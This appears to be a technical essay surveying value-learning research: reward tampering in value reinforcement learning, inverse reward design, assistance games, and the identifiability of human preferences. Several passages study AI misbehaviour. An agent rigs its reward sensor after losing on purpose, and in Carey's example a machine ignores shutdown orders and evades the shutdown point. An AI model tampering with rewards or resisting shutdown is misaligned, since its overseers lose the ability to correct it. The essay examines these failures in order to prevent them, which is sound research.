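A program that refers to "this person" must specify which parts of the physical world belong to her, and which of her statements to use if she says different things on different days. The hopeful participant accepted that a formal description of a human has to come either from the designers, who would need a great deal of neuroscience, or from the AI system's own observations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel built a formal decision theory that deals with part of this problem. Its central operation, the bridge transform, determines roughly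 which computations the physical universe carries out, which lets an agent locate itself there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a protocol based on this theory that should reliably learn a user's values and act on them, but presents it as a hypothesis.

The word "intelligent" needs a definition too. An online post, *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve things that help with almost any final goal, such as gathering energy. By that definition, a contented person who gathers little would score low, whatever they valued.

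A designer could try to avoid defining "mistake". Christiano proposed specifying a simulated person in a virtual environment, letting that person deliberate for a very long time, and using whatever utility function they finally typed into a terminal. The designer doesn't have to model the person's mistakes, because the person has time to find and correct them. But the designer does have to formally specify the person, the environment, and the language in which the person writes the answer.

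Nobody can calculate how long the whole rule would be, since no general method computes the length of the shortest program for a task. A working program would set an upper limit, but so far the proposals leave their longest parts undefined. The argument from length is strongest where those parts are easy to fill in. In the office, the people are on a list and the picks are in a log, so a few lines can replace 22,000 digits.

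### Rewards as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning is a small enough case to show what it means for a specification to be evidence. A principal, such as a chess judge, sees the state *s* of the world and gives it the reward $u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent sees only what its sensor reports, which may be something else if the agent has tampered with the sensor. Of the agent's two sets of probabilities, *B* forecasts states and sensor readings, and *C* covers the candidate utility functions. The likelihood is the all-or-nothing rule that made the unconstrained agent behave like a reward maximizer:

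$$C(r \mid s, u) = 1 \text{ if } u(s) = r, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the agent can steer a game to either a neutral position or a loss. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidate utility functions, while the loss is worth −1 under the true candidate $u_1$ and 1 under a false candidate $u_2$. The agent's prior is ⅔ for $u_1$ and ⅓ for $u_2$. If its actions are unrestricted, it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward is impossible for a loss under $u_1$, so the agent assigns $u_2$ probability 1 and values the loss at 1. It prefers this to the neutral position, which is worth 0 whatever the sensor reports.

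The condition that the two sets of probabilities agree permits an action only if $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward *r* in every state *s* that the action might bring about. Rigging the sensor fails this test, because *B* then gives a reward of 1 for the loss probability 1, while *C* gives it only ⅓, the probability of $u_2$. For the actions that remain, take the posterior of a candidate *u* after each possible reward and average these, weighting each by the forecast $B(r \mid s)$. Bayes' rule puts $C(r \mid s)$ in the denominator of every posterior, and this cancels the equal weight. What is left is the prior $C(u)$ times the sum of the likelihoods of all the rewards under *u*, and that sum is 1. The average is therefore $C(u)$ again, so no permitted action can be expected to shift the agent's probabilities towards an easier goal, and an action is worth

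$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes sensor readings. Losing is now worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The designers do not have to foresee which movements would corrupt the sensor, or tell from the agent's internal states whether the agent has corrupted it. Everitt and Hutter expect both to be very hard. They also ran a toy version with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always reported −3, and one always reported 3, the maximum. An ordinary reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, all the actions permitted to the constrained agent led to accurate sensors.

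The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and extending it to a sequence of actions was an open question. It also rules out only the motive to tamper. A sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position passes the test, because both candidates predict 0 there.

The designer still has to supply the forecasts *B*, the pool of candidates, a prior *C* that agrees with *B* whenever the sensor is accurate, and the likelihood. For a finite pool, the designer can calculate the prior from *B* if they can name a few states in which the sensor is certain to be accurate. Ten candidates and seven possible rewards require at least two such states, and two well-chosen ones were enough in the experiment. This is much less to specify than a utility function for chess, let alone one for making people happy, because the judge supplies the goal one reward at a time.

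The likelihood is shorter than any written goal, but it assumes the judge never makes mistakes. Suppose the judge misreads the board and gives 1 for a loss, and the sensor reports that reward unaltered. The true candidate $u_1$ drops to probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it. If the agent played more games, it would try to lose them all. An erroneous reward therefore does more harm as evidence than as an ordinary reward, since a reward maximizer that averaged its past rewards would recover from one mistake. The protection against tampering comes from the constraint on actions, not from the likelihood.

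Everitt and Hutter note that their framework also covers other kinds of evidence. If *r* is an action the principal takes, then $C(r \mid s, u)$ is the probability that a person with utility function *u* takes it in state *s*. This version allows for mistakes, but someone must decide how probable each mistake is, as the designers of rules A and B had to.

### The written reward as an observation

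*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to the designer's own work. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that optimises the reward as written may drive into it.

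The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer intended, and assumes the designer wrote it with particular surroundings in mind. People interpret one another in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

The formal version describes a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A reward is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum $w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. The likelihood of the written weights $\tilde{w}$, if the intended weights are $w^*$, is

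$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right)$$

$\tilde{M}$ is the training environment Alice had in mind, and π gives the routes she would expect the robot to take there if she gave it $\tilde{w}$. The expectation is the average value of those routes under the intended weights, so Alice is more likely to write a reward if it would lead to better behaviour in that environment. The number β sets how reliably she picks good rewards. Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all the rewards she might have written turns it into a probability.

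Suppose that every step costs 1 and that the training map offers a path of ten dirt cells or a shortcut of six grass cells. Grass may be harmless, or it may cost an extra 1.5 per cell. The dirt path is worth −10 either way. The shortcut is worth −6 if grass is harmless and −15 if it is not. Alice writes a reward that sends the robot along the dirt. To keep the sum short, suppose that her only alternative was a reward that would have sent it over the grass. With β = 1, the probability of what she wrote is

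$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10} + e^{-15}} \approx 0.99 \quad \text{if grass is bad,} \qquad \frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10} + e^{-6}} \approx 0.02 \quad \text{if it is harmless}$$

so the odds that grass is bad rise by a factor of about 55. With β = 0.1 the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.40, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6.

The training map has no lava, so every route crosses zero lava cells. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero throughout the likelihood, including in the total, and drops out. The robot learns nothing from the number Alice's reward gives lava, and its probabilities for the lava weight stay the same as in the prior, assuming the prior treats the weights as independent. The method's main advantage is that the robot can tell which parts of its instructions Alice had reason to get right.

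### Alice's robot and the lava

How the robot acts on its uncertainty depends on a separate choice of planning rule. Suppose the robot can now take a route of eight cells, two of them lava, or a detour of twelve cells without any. Lava may add −10, 0 or 10 per cell, with equal probability. These values average to zero, so the short route has an expected value of −8, while the detour is worth −12. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore drives over the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average over a set of rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. This equivalence underlies the complaint that a value learner is a fixed-goal agent. Their robot instead samples reward weights from its posterior and picks the route whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. The short route is worth −28 in the worst case, so the robot takes the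 detour.

They tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often the robot ran into lava, and compared their method with a robot that followed the written reward literally. There were four versions of the task:

- The robot could recognize lava, but the training map had none.
- Two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but at test time lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
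- The robot received only 50 raw measurements of each cell, and its reward was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
- The robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, and its reward depended on the result.

In the first two versions, the robot reliably avoided lava and went less often to cells that looked like a target to only one sensor. The results were essentially the same in the third, even though the robot had not been given any concept of lava. The fourth was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

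The experiments did not test people designing rewards. The researchers drew the written reward at random in the first two versions and set it themselves in the others, for example at +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They had chosen the planning method by comparing several on tasks of the first two kinds, where assuming the worst separately for each cell worked much better than assuming it once for the whole route. The results therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, on tasks for which the researchers had tuned the planner.

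### Longer but safer in one respect

Alice has to supply more than she would if the robot took her reward literally. She still writes the reward, and a good deal must be fixed around it:

| What the designer fixes | What an error does |
|---|---|
| Features that the reward can depend on | The pool may contain nothing close to the true reward, for instance if terrain reaches the robot only as colour values |
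| Prior over the weights | It alone determines what the robot expects of anything absent from training |
| Training environment | If the recorded map contains lava that Alice overlooked, a reward that ignores lava becomes evidence that lava is harmless |
| β | If it is too high, the robot trusts a careless reward; if too low, it learns little from a careful one |
| Model of how the robot behaves | The robot misjudges what Alice expected her reward to achieve |
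| Rule for handling risk | The robot may avoid good things as well as bad ones |

The last item also requires the designer to choose a point of comparison, because worst cases depend on where the zero of the scale lies. If the point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If it is the average behaviour in training, the robot tries to do something familiar. The second option worked best in the preliminary tests, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary with the situation. They also note that a robot planning for the worst will avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

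The list is longer than a written reward, but some of its items are easier to get right. Alice knows which maps she used and can watch how the robot behaves on them under her reward. If the robot follows a written reward literally, that reward has to be right wherever the robot might go, including places she has never imagined. The new method makes omissions less dangerous, but it does much less about errors on the training maps. If Alice mistakenly rewards driving over a flower bed on her training map, the robot will probably conclude that she wanted this, and a high β will make it more certain. The error model treats her mistakes as independent, so a bias that runs through all her rewards looks like a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors and studies with human designers as future work.

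They expect that the best use of the robot's uncertainty will be to ask the designer further questions. In the example above, a robot that maximizes expected reward and could learn the lava weight before setting out would take the detour if the reward for lava were −10 per cell and the short route otherwise. Its average reward would be (−12 − 8 + 12) / 3 ≈ −2.7, against −8 for driving ahead without asking, so the answer would be worth up to about 5 in reward. The robot would be careful even without the worst-case rule. But it would need a likelihood for Alice's answers, and she may choose her words differently when she knows what the robot will do with them than when she is only writing down a reward.

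## Assistance games: deriving the likelihood from an assumed human

If Alice answers with the robot in mind, a likelihood that assumes she isn't thinking about it will lead to wrong conclusions about what she wants. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley proposed treating the person and the machine as two players in one game. The person's behavior then follows from her goals in the game, and the likelihood follows from her behavior.

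### One reward, two players

In Russell's general description, a person has preferences about the future and acts roughly according to them. The machine's only objective is to satisfy those preferences, but it starts out explicitly uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined this formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers the reward function that person is pursuing, usually assuming the person pursues it efficiently. They saw two problems with using this to give machines the right values. A robot that watched people in the morning and adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot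 very little, because she has no reason to show it where the spare supplies are or what to do when somebody leaves the pot on the hot plate.

Their game, which other researchers call an assistance game, consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states. $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, and *T* gives the probability of each next state after each pair of actions. $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, whose formula is known except for the parameter θ, which belongs to the set Θ. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of θ, and γ discounts later rewards.

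The game begins by drawing a starting state and a θ from $P_0$, a distribution both players know. Only the person sees θ, which in the office would be "wants tea" or "wants coffee". At each step, the person and the robot see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer having to write in either as a goal.

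Russell rejects the charge that this only moves the problem up a level. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, he argued that someone told to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress if they instead write down an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. He added that the machine should start from a weak prior that rules out very little, and that even if its utility function ended up 0.1% off the true one, people would get at least 99.9% of what a perfect machine could give them, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that any rule people now know how to state would end up far from human values. Russell's comparison depends on the proof. Anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but the proofs about assistance games hold only for a person who behaves as the game assumes.

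### How the assumed policy becomes the likelihood

Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average. This is in general extremely hard when cooperating players see different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see, and who tells each of them in advance how to act on anything that they alone know. Here the only private knowledge is θ, which never changes, so the coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state of the world. Each hidden state is a pair of *s* and θ, so there are $|S| \times |\Theta|$ of them. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ.

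The coordinator still has many options, because an instruction to the person must name an action for every possible θ. With two drinks and two values of θ there are four such instructions, but with two drinks and twenty values of θ there are over a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to shrink the problem by an exponential factor, and also drops the requirement that she be perfectly rational.

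An instruction to the person also defines a likelihood. For example, "Pick coffee if you want coffee and tea if you want tea" sets the probability of each pick under each θ. A person with parameter θ takes action *a* in state *s* with probability $\pi^H(a \mid s, b; \theta)$, where *b* is the robot's current probabilities for θ. The robot uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that what the robot concludes from an action depends on the person's entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

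In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally probable. She makes two items, and the robot sees them and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot will respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but if the robot responds with 50 of each, she gets another 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is best for her whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, so a robot that expects her to play well will take one of each as a sign that θ is in that range.

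The number 41/92 follows from how many items each player can make and from the assumption that both play as well as possible, so nobody had to choose it. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to such a person, but that ignoring the robot is not always the person's best response to a robot that learns this way.

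They also simulated this on a grid with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot assumed that its teacher was simply heading for the reward, but it learned significantly more from a simulated teacher who chose an informative route than from one who behaved as it assumed. The one free setting was how close to optimal the robot expected the teacher to be, and an intermediate value worked best. If the robot expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

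### One cup of coffee

Suppose the office agent has seen the person choose a drink only once, and she chose coffee. An agent with rule A assumes an ordinary, slightly careless person who picks the drink she wants 80% of the time, so it puts the odds that she wants coffee at 0.80 / 0.20, or 4 to 1.

Another agent assumes that she knows it is learning and picks in order to teach it. Suppose she considers what probability the first agent would assign to the truth after each pick. If she wants coffee, that probability is 0.8 after she picks coffee and 0.2 after she picks tea. Let her odds of picking coffee be $e^{\kappa (0.8 - 0.2)}$, where κ measures how much she cares about teaching. With κ = 7.66 the odds are 99 to 1, so the second agent concludes from the same cup that she wants coffee with probability 0.99. With κ = 5 the odds would be 20 to 1. The game determines the form of the likelihood,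 but someone still has to choose κ.

Let serving the right drink be worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and let each agent have the option of asking first, which settles the matter at a cost of 0.1. The first agent expects 0.8 from serving coffee and 0.9 from asking, so it asks. The second expects 0.99 from serving coffee at once. What they actually achieve on average depends on the person:

| | She picks as usual | She picks to teach |
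|---|---|---|
| Agent assumes ordinary picks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent assumes teaching | 0.80 | 0.99 |

If the second agent is wrong about her, it will be overconfident and skip a question worth asking, whereas the first agent, if wrong, will ask an unnecessary one.

### Literal and pedagogic people

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the four cases come out in this order in every game with a shared payoff. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal, and pedagogic if she tries to teach it. A literal or pedagogic robot is one that assumes the corresponding kind of person. Let $H_0$ and $R_0$ be the literal person and robot, $H_1$ and $R_1$ the pedagogic ones, and *U* the payoff. Then

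$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because $R_0$ is the best reply to $H_0$, and the last because $R_1$ is the best reply to $H_1$. The middle one requires only that the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. So a robot that mistakes a literal person for a pedagogic one never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

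They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 online participants moved through grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group learned that somebody else would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. Each robot watched the routes and guessed which of the eight reward functions was true.

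The literal robot guessed more accurately with both groups. Its lead with the group that was trying to teach was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted that the pedagogic robot would do better there. The pedagogic robot did do better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly. Real teachers were more varied, and the pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which the other 30% behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even 90% would have beaten the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

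A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it guessed their goals no better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how this can happen. For nine observations of people whose goals are known, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another model does. But when Bayes' rule is used to infer the goals from the behaviour, the other model gives the true goals a higher probability, 4/27 against 1/8. Milli and Dragan warn designers against replacing the problem of specifying objectives with the "equally, if not more, difficult problem of *human specification*".

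This is one experiment on a very small task, and it tested one model of teaching. But researchers had already fitted that model to these participants, and the pedagogic robot had the right list of reward functions. Neither condition is likely to hold in a harder domain.

### A person whom the literal robot cannot correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a literal robot can leave a person helpless. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. Shape X needs both new blocks at the side. Shape Y needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants X has to start at the side, while someone who wants Y can start with either. If the two starts are equally likely for Y, a block at the side is twice as probable under X as under Y, so it doubles the odds of X.

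Suppose the robot started with a probability of 0.2 for X. If the person starts at the side, the odds of X rise from 1:4 to 1:2, so the robot still thinks Y is more likely and puts its own block on top. If she starts on top, the robot is certain that she wants Y and adds a block at the side. Either way, she gets Y. This happens whenever the prior for X is below ⅓, and assuming a more rational person doesn't help.

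Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build their robot in stages. They imagine a person who ignores the robot, then a robot that expects such a person, then a person who plays to that robot, and finally a robot that expects that person. Someone who wanted Y would now start on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the person wants X. Anyone who plays this way can get either shape, even if the robot thought it very improbable.

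The two results are compatible. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. With a prior of 0.2 for X, the literal robot earns 1.6 on average with either kind of person, because those who want Y get 2 and those who want X get 0. The final robot earns 2 with people who signal as its model assumes. With ordinary people it earns 1.2 on average. Those who want X now get 2, but half of those who want Y start at the side, and the robot finishes the wrong shape for them. Milli and Dragan's ranking uses the average over goals, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are concerned with the person whose goal the robot considers unlikely. They argue that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, but it also responds to signals that people never meant to send.

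Their proof covers only games in which each goal has a penalty-free move that signals that goal and no other. They checked it by calculation rather than with human players.

### What the game takes for granted

Both block-building robots choose between X and Y because a designer put only X and Y in Θ. The definition of an assistance game also assumes that θ exists, that it keeps one value throughout, and that the person knows it. Astral Codex Ten's author had written and rewritten his article several times, and doubted that this revealed a preference for writing and deleting articles. What θ would refer to in his case, outside the game, is a separate question.

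The definition also assumes that somebody has settled who the person is. It has one human player with a list of possible actions, and the robot always sees which action she takes. A robot in an office has only sensor readings, and if a colleague sometimes orders on her account, it will mistake the colleague's tastes for hers.

Finally, the definition does not specify how she plays. The optimal pair of policies depends on both players being able to agree on a plan before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the solution might help to train people as teachers.

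*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works out what can happen if the formula for the reward is itself wrong. In its example, the person recommends an action and the machine decides. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error and the machine computes 2 + 52θ instead. It then considers the risky action best for either θ and takes it whatever the person recommends. In 5% of games, the error occurs and θ is 1, so the reward is −50. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05, and the person would do better not to switch the machine on.

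The sign error corrupts the likelihood too, because the machine derives it from the reward. The machine assumes that the person recommends the best action at least 99% of the time. Under its faulty formula the risky action is always best, so it treats a recommendation of the safe action as a mistake, equally probable under both values of θ, and learns nothing from it. It learns nothing from an order to shut down either. This machine ignores people from its first move, whereas the problem of fully updated deference arises once a machine has learned all it can.

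Carey then hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But if there is a way round the place where shutdown is possible, the faulty machine takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it works properly. A reward equal to what it would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the machine's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that total.

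Earlier theorems had shown that a machine that overrides people does no harm on average if its posterior is correct. Carey's machine has a wrong posterior that more evidence will not fix, and he notes that a wrong prior would have the same effect. He would rather shutdown depend on one small, verified module than on an entire prior and reward function. His 10% chance of error is illustrative, and with his payoffs the game becomes worth playing once that chance falls below about 6%. The example does show that the theorems give no protection when their premises are mistaken, which is the kind of mistake a shutdown button is meant for.

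### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a blueprint, helped by an assistant that cannot see the blueprint. The reward is +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely, apparently because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and it learned to do nothing. Their method, also called AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search ahead for good moves.

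The assistant trains with a simulated person, and its network learns which houses go with which of that person's actions, which replaces a written likelihood. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidate models for the simulated person, using recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. They measured cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people did, and how much of a house each model completed in ten minutes when building alone.

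| Simulated person | Cross entropy when people built alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to maximize reward, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings, with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model approximates the noisily optimal person that theorists usually assume, and it predicted real people worst. Laidlaw and colleagues used the fourth model to train an assistant, which built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate the expert helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on written examples, built about 3%.

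In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they had broken one or two.

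This is good evidence that the planning half of the problem is tractable, and that a likelihood learned from a few hours of play can be good enough to help strangers. The researchers could learn that likelihood from the recordings because they had given each person a blueprint, so they knew what that person was trying to build. There is no blueprint to compare someone's actions with when she orders a drink, let alone when she plans a city.

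Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, written task descriptions would serve as θ, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to deceive the user, since the judge would know the task. But the likelihood would depend on how well the first model imitates a person with a given task, and the reward on how well the second interprets the task description.

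### A statement of the problem or a method?

In his exchange with Vendrov, Christiano suggested that critics such as Yudkowsky might call the assistance game a restatement of the problem, to be compared with other statements of it and not with proposed solutions. They might add that it is perhaps a reasonable way to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about robots killing people. Christiano wasn't sure the critics would put it this way. Vendrov agreed with the description and said that having a precise mathematical object to point to had helped him in talking to AI researchers.

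Hadfield-Menell and colleagues invite this reading by presenting the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. But the game has also produced methods. Once somebody has fixed the person's policy, finding the robot's best response is a well-defined computational task, and work since 2016 has made it much easier. For choosing that policy, the game only states the problem. Even that statement assumes that people have a fixed θ and know it, so anyone who doubts either assumption will say that it describes a different problem from the one they face.

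Rules A and B from the office are both possible policies for the human player, and the definition gives a designer no reason to choose one over the other.

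## The case that no amount of data can supply the likelihood

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a designer with no reason to prefer rule A to rule B can't leave the choice to the data. On their account, an agent could start with both rules and a thousand others and keep whichever best predicts what people do, and this would fail however much it observed.

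### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants. The planner *p* is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including skill, habit, forgetfulness and bias. Formally, a planner takes a reward function and returns a policy:

$$p : \mathcal{R} \to \Pi, \qquad p(R) = \pi$$

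Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions and Π the set of policies. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, and a clumsy one returns something worse. Nobody can directly observe the planner *p* or the reward function *R*, only the policy π. Like Christiano, they assume that the agent already knows the whole policy, so the remaining question is which pairs (*p*, *R*) produce π.

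Suppose a worker picks tea from Monday to Thursday and coffee on Friday, when her colleagues all have coffee together. Most people would say that she likes tea and goes along with the group on Fridays. At least four other accounts produce exactly the same picks:

| Account | How she chooses | What she wants | What an agent serving that want orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Copies her colleagues on Fridays, otherwise gets what she wants | Tea | Tea every day |
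| Rational | Always gets what she wants | Whatever she picks that day | Tea, but coffee on Fridays |
| Indifferent | Follows a fixed timetable | Nothing | Anything |
| Contrary | Always gets what she wants least | Whatever she does not pick that day | Coffee, but tea on Fridays |
| Reasonable, reversed | Copies her colleagues on Fridays, otherwise gets the opposite of what she wants | Coffee | Coffee every day |

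Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, indifferent and contrary accounts degenerate. The rational account uses a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The contrary account negates both the reward function and the planner. The indifferent planner returns the person's policy π for every reward function, so any reward function fits the behaviour. This proves their first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function some planner maps the reward function to the policy, and they call the proof trivial.

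Asking the worker does not help, because her policy includes her answers. If she says on Friday evening that she would rather have had tea, her statement fits both the rational account, in which she wanted to say so, and the contrary account, in which saying so was what she wanted least.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves a reward function partly open, but the gaps they knew of were milder. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes no choice. If the person's surroundings leave some wants untested, an observer can watch her in other surroundings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what remains open when the designer already knows how the person plans. Her behaviour then fixes the reward function up to changes of the form

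$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s)$$

where β discounts later rewards, *s′* is the next situation and Φ is any bounded function of the situation. A bonus for entering the kitchen and a matching charge on the next step have this form. They cancel, so the worker behaves as before, and an agent that believed in the bonus would still choose well for her in the same office. With an unknown planner, the agent cannot even tell whether she wants a thing or its opposite.

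### What this does to the likelihood

If the planner is unknown, the probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\; P(p)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this likelihood is undefined until someone supplies *P(p)*, the probability of each planner. They see this as a case of David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further assumption.

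An even-handed choice of *P(p)* does not help. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what *p* would do, so that −*p* with the reward function −*R* produces the same policy as *p* with *R*. If a designer gives *p* and −*p* the same probability for every *p*, the sums for *R* and −*R* contain the same terms, and every policy is equally probable whether the person's reward function is *R* or −*R*. To distinguish the two, the designer has to give some planners a higher probability than their opposites before seeing any evidence.

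An agent that acts without such a likelihood risks a lot. The regret of a policy σ under a reward function *R* is the difference between the best total reward anyone could get under *R* and what σ gets. A theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply here, gives for every σ

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\sigma', R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R)$$

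When an agent serves one of two drinks, each worth between −1 and 1, its regret is largest, at 2, if it serves a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1. An agent that always serves tea risks this regret. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin averages 0 in the same case, so its regret is 1, half the maximum. The theorem shows that no agent can guarantee a lower regret.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

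Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. One would expect this preference to rule out the contrary worker. The formal version of this preference assigns lower probability to accounts with greater algorithmic complexity *K*.

However, anyone with a program for an account that fits can run its planner on its reward function and get π. So the account's program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate accounts need only a program for π and a few extra lines, such as "return π whatever the reward". For every account (*p*, *R*) that fits,

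$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad K(-p, -R) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner, 0 is the reward function that is zero everywhere, and *c* is the length of the extra lines. The rational and contrary accounts satisfy the same bound as the indifferent one. All three are therefore about as simple as any account can be, and reversing an account hardly changes its length.

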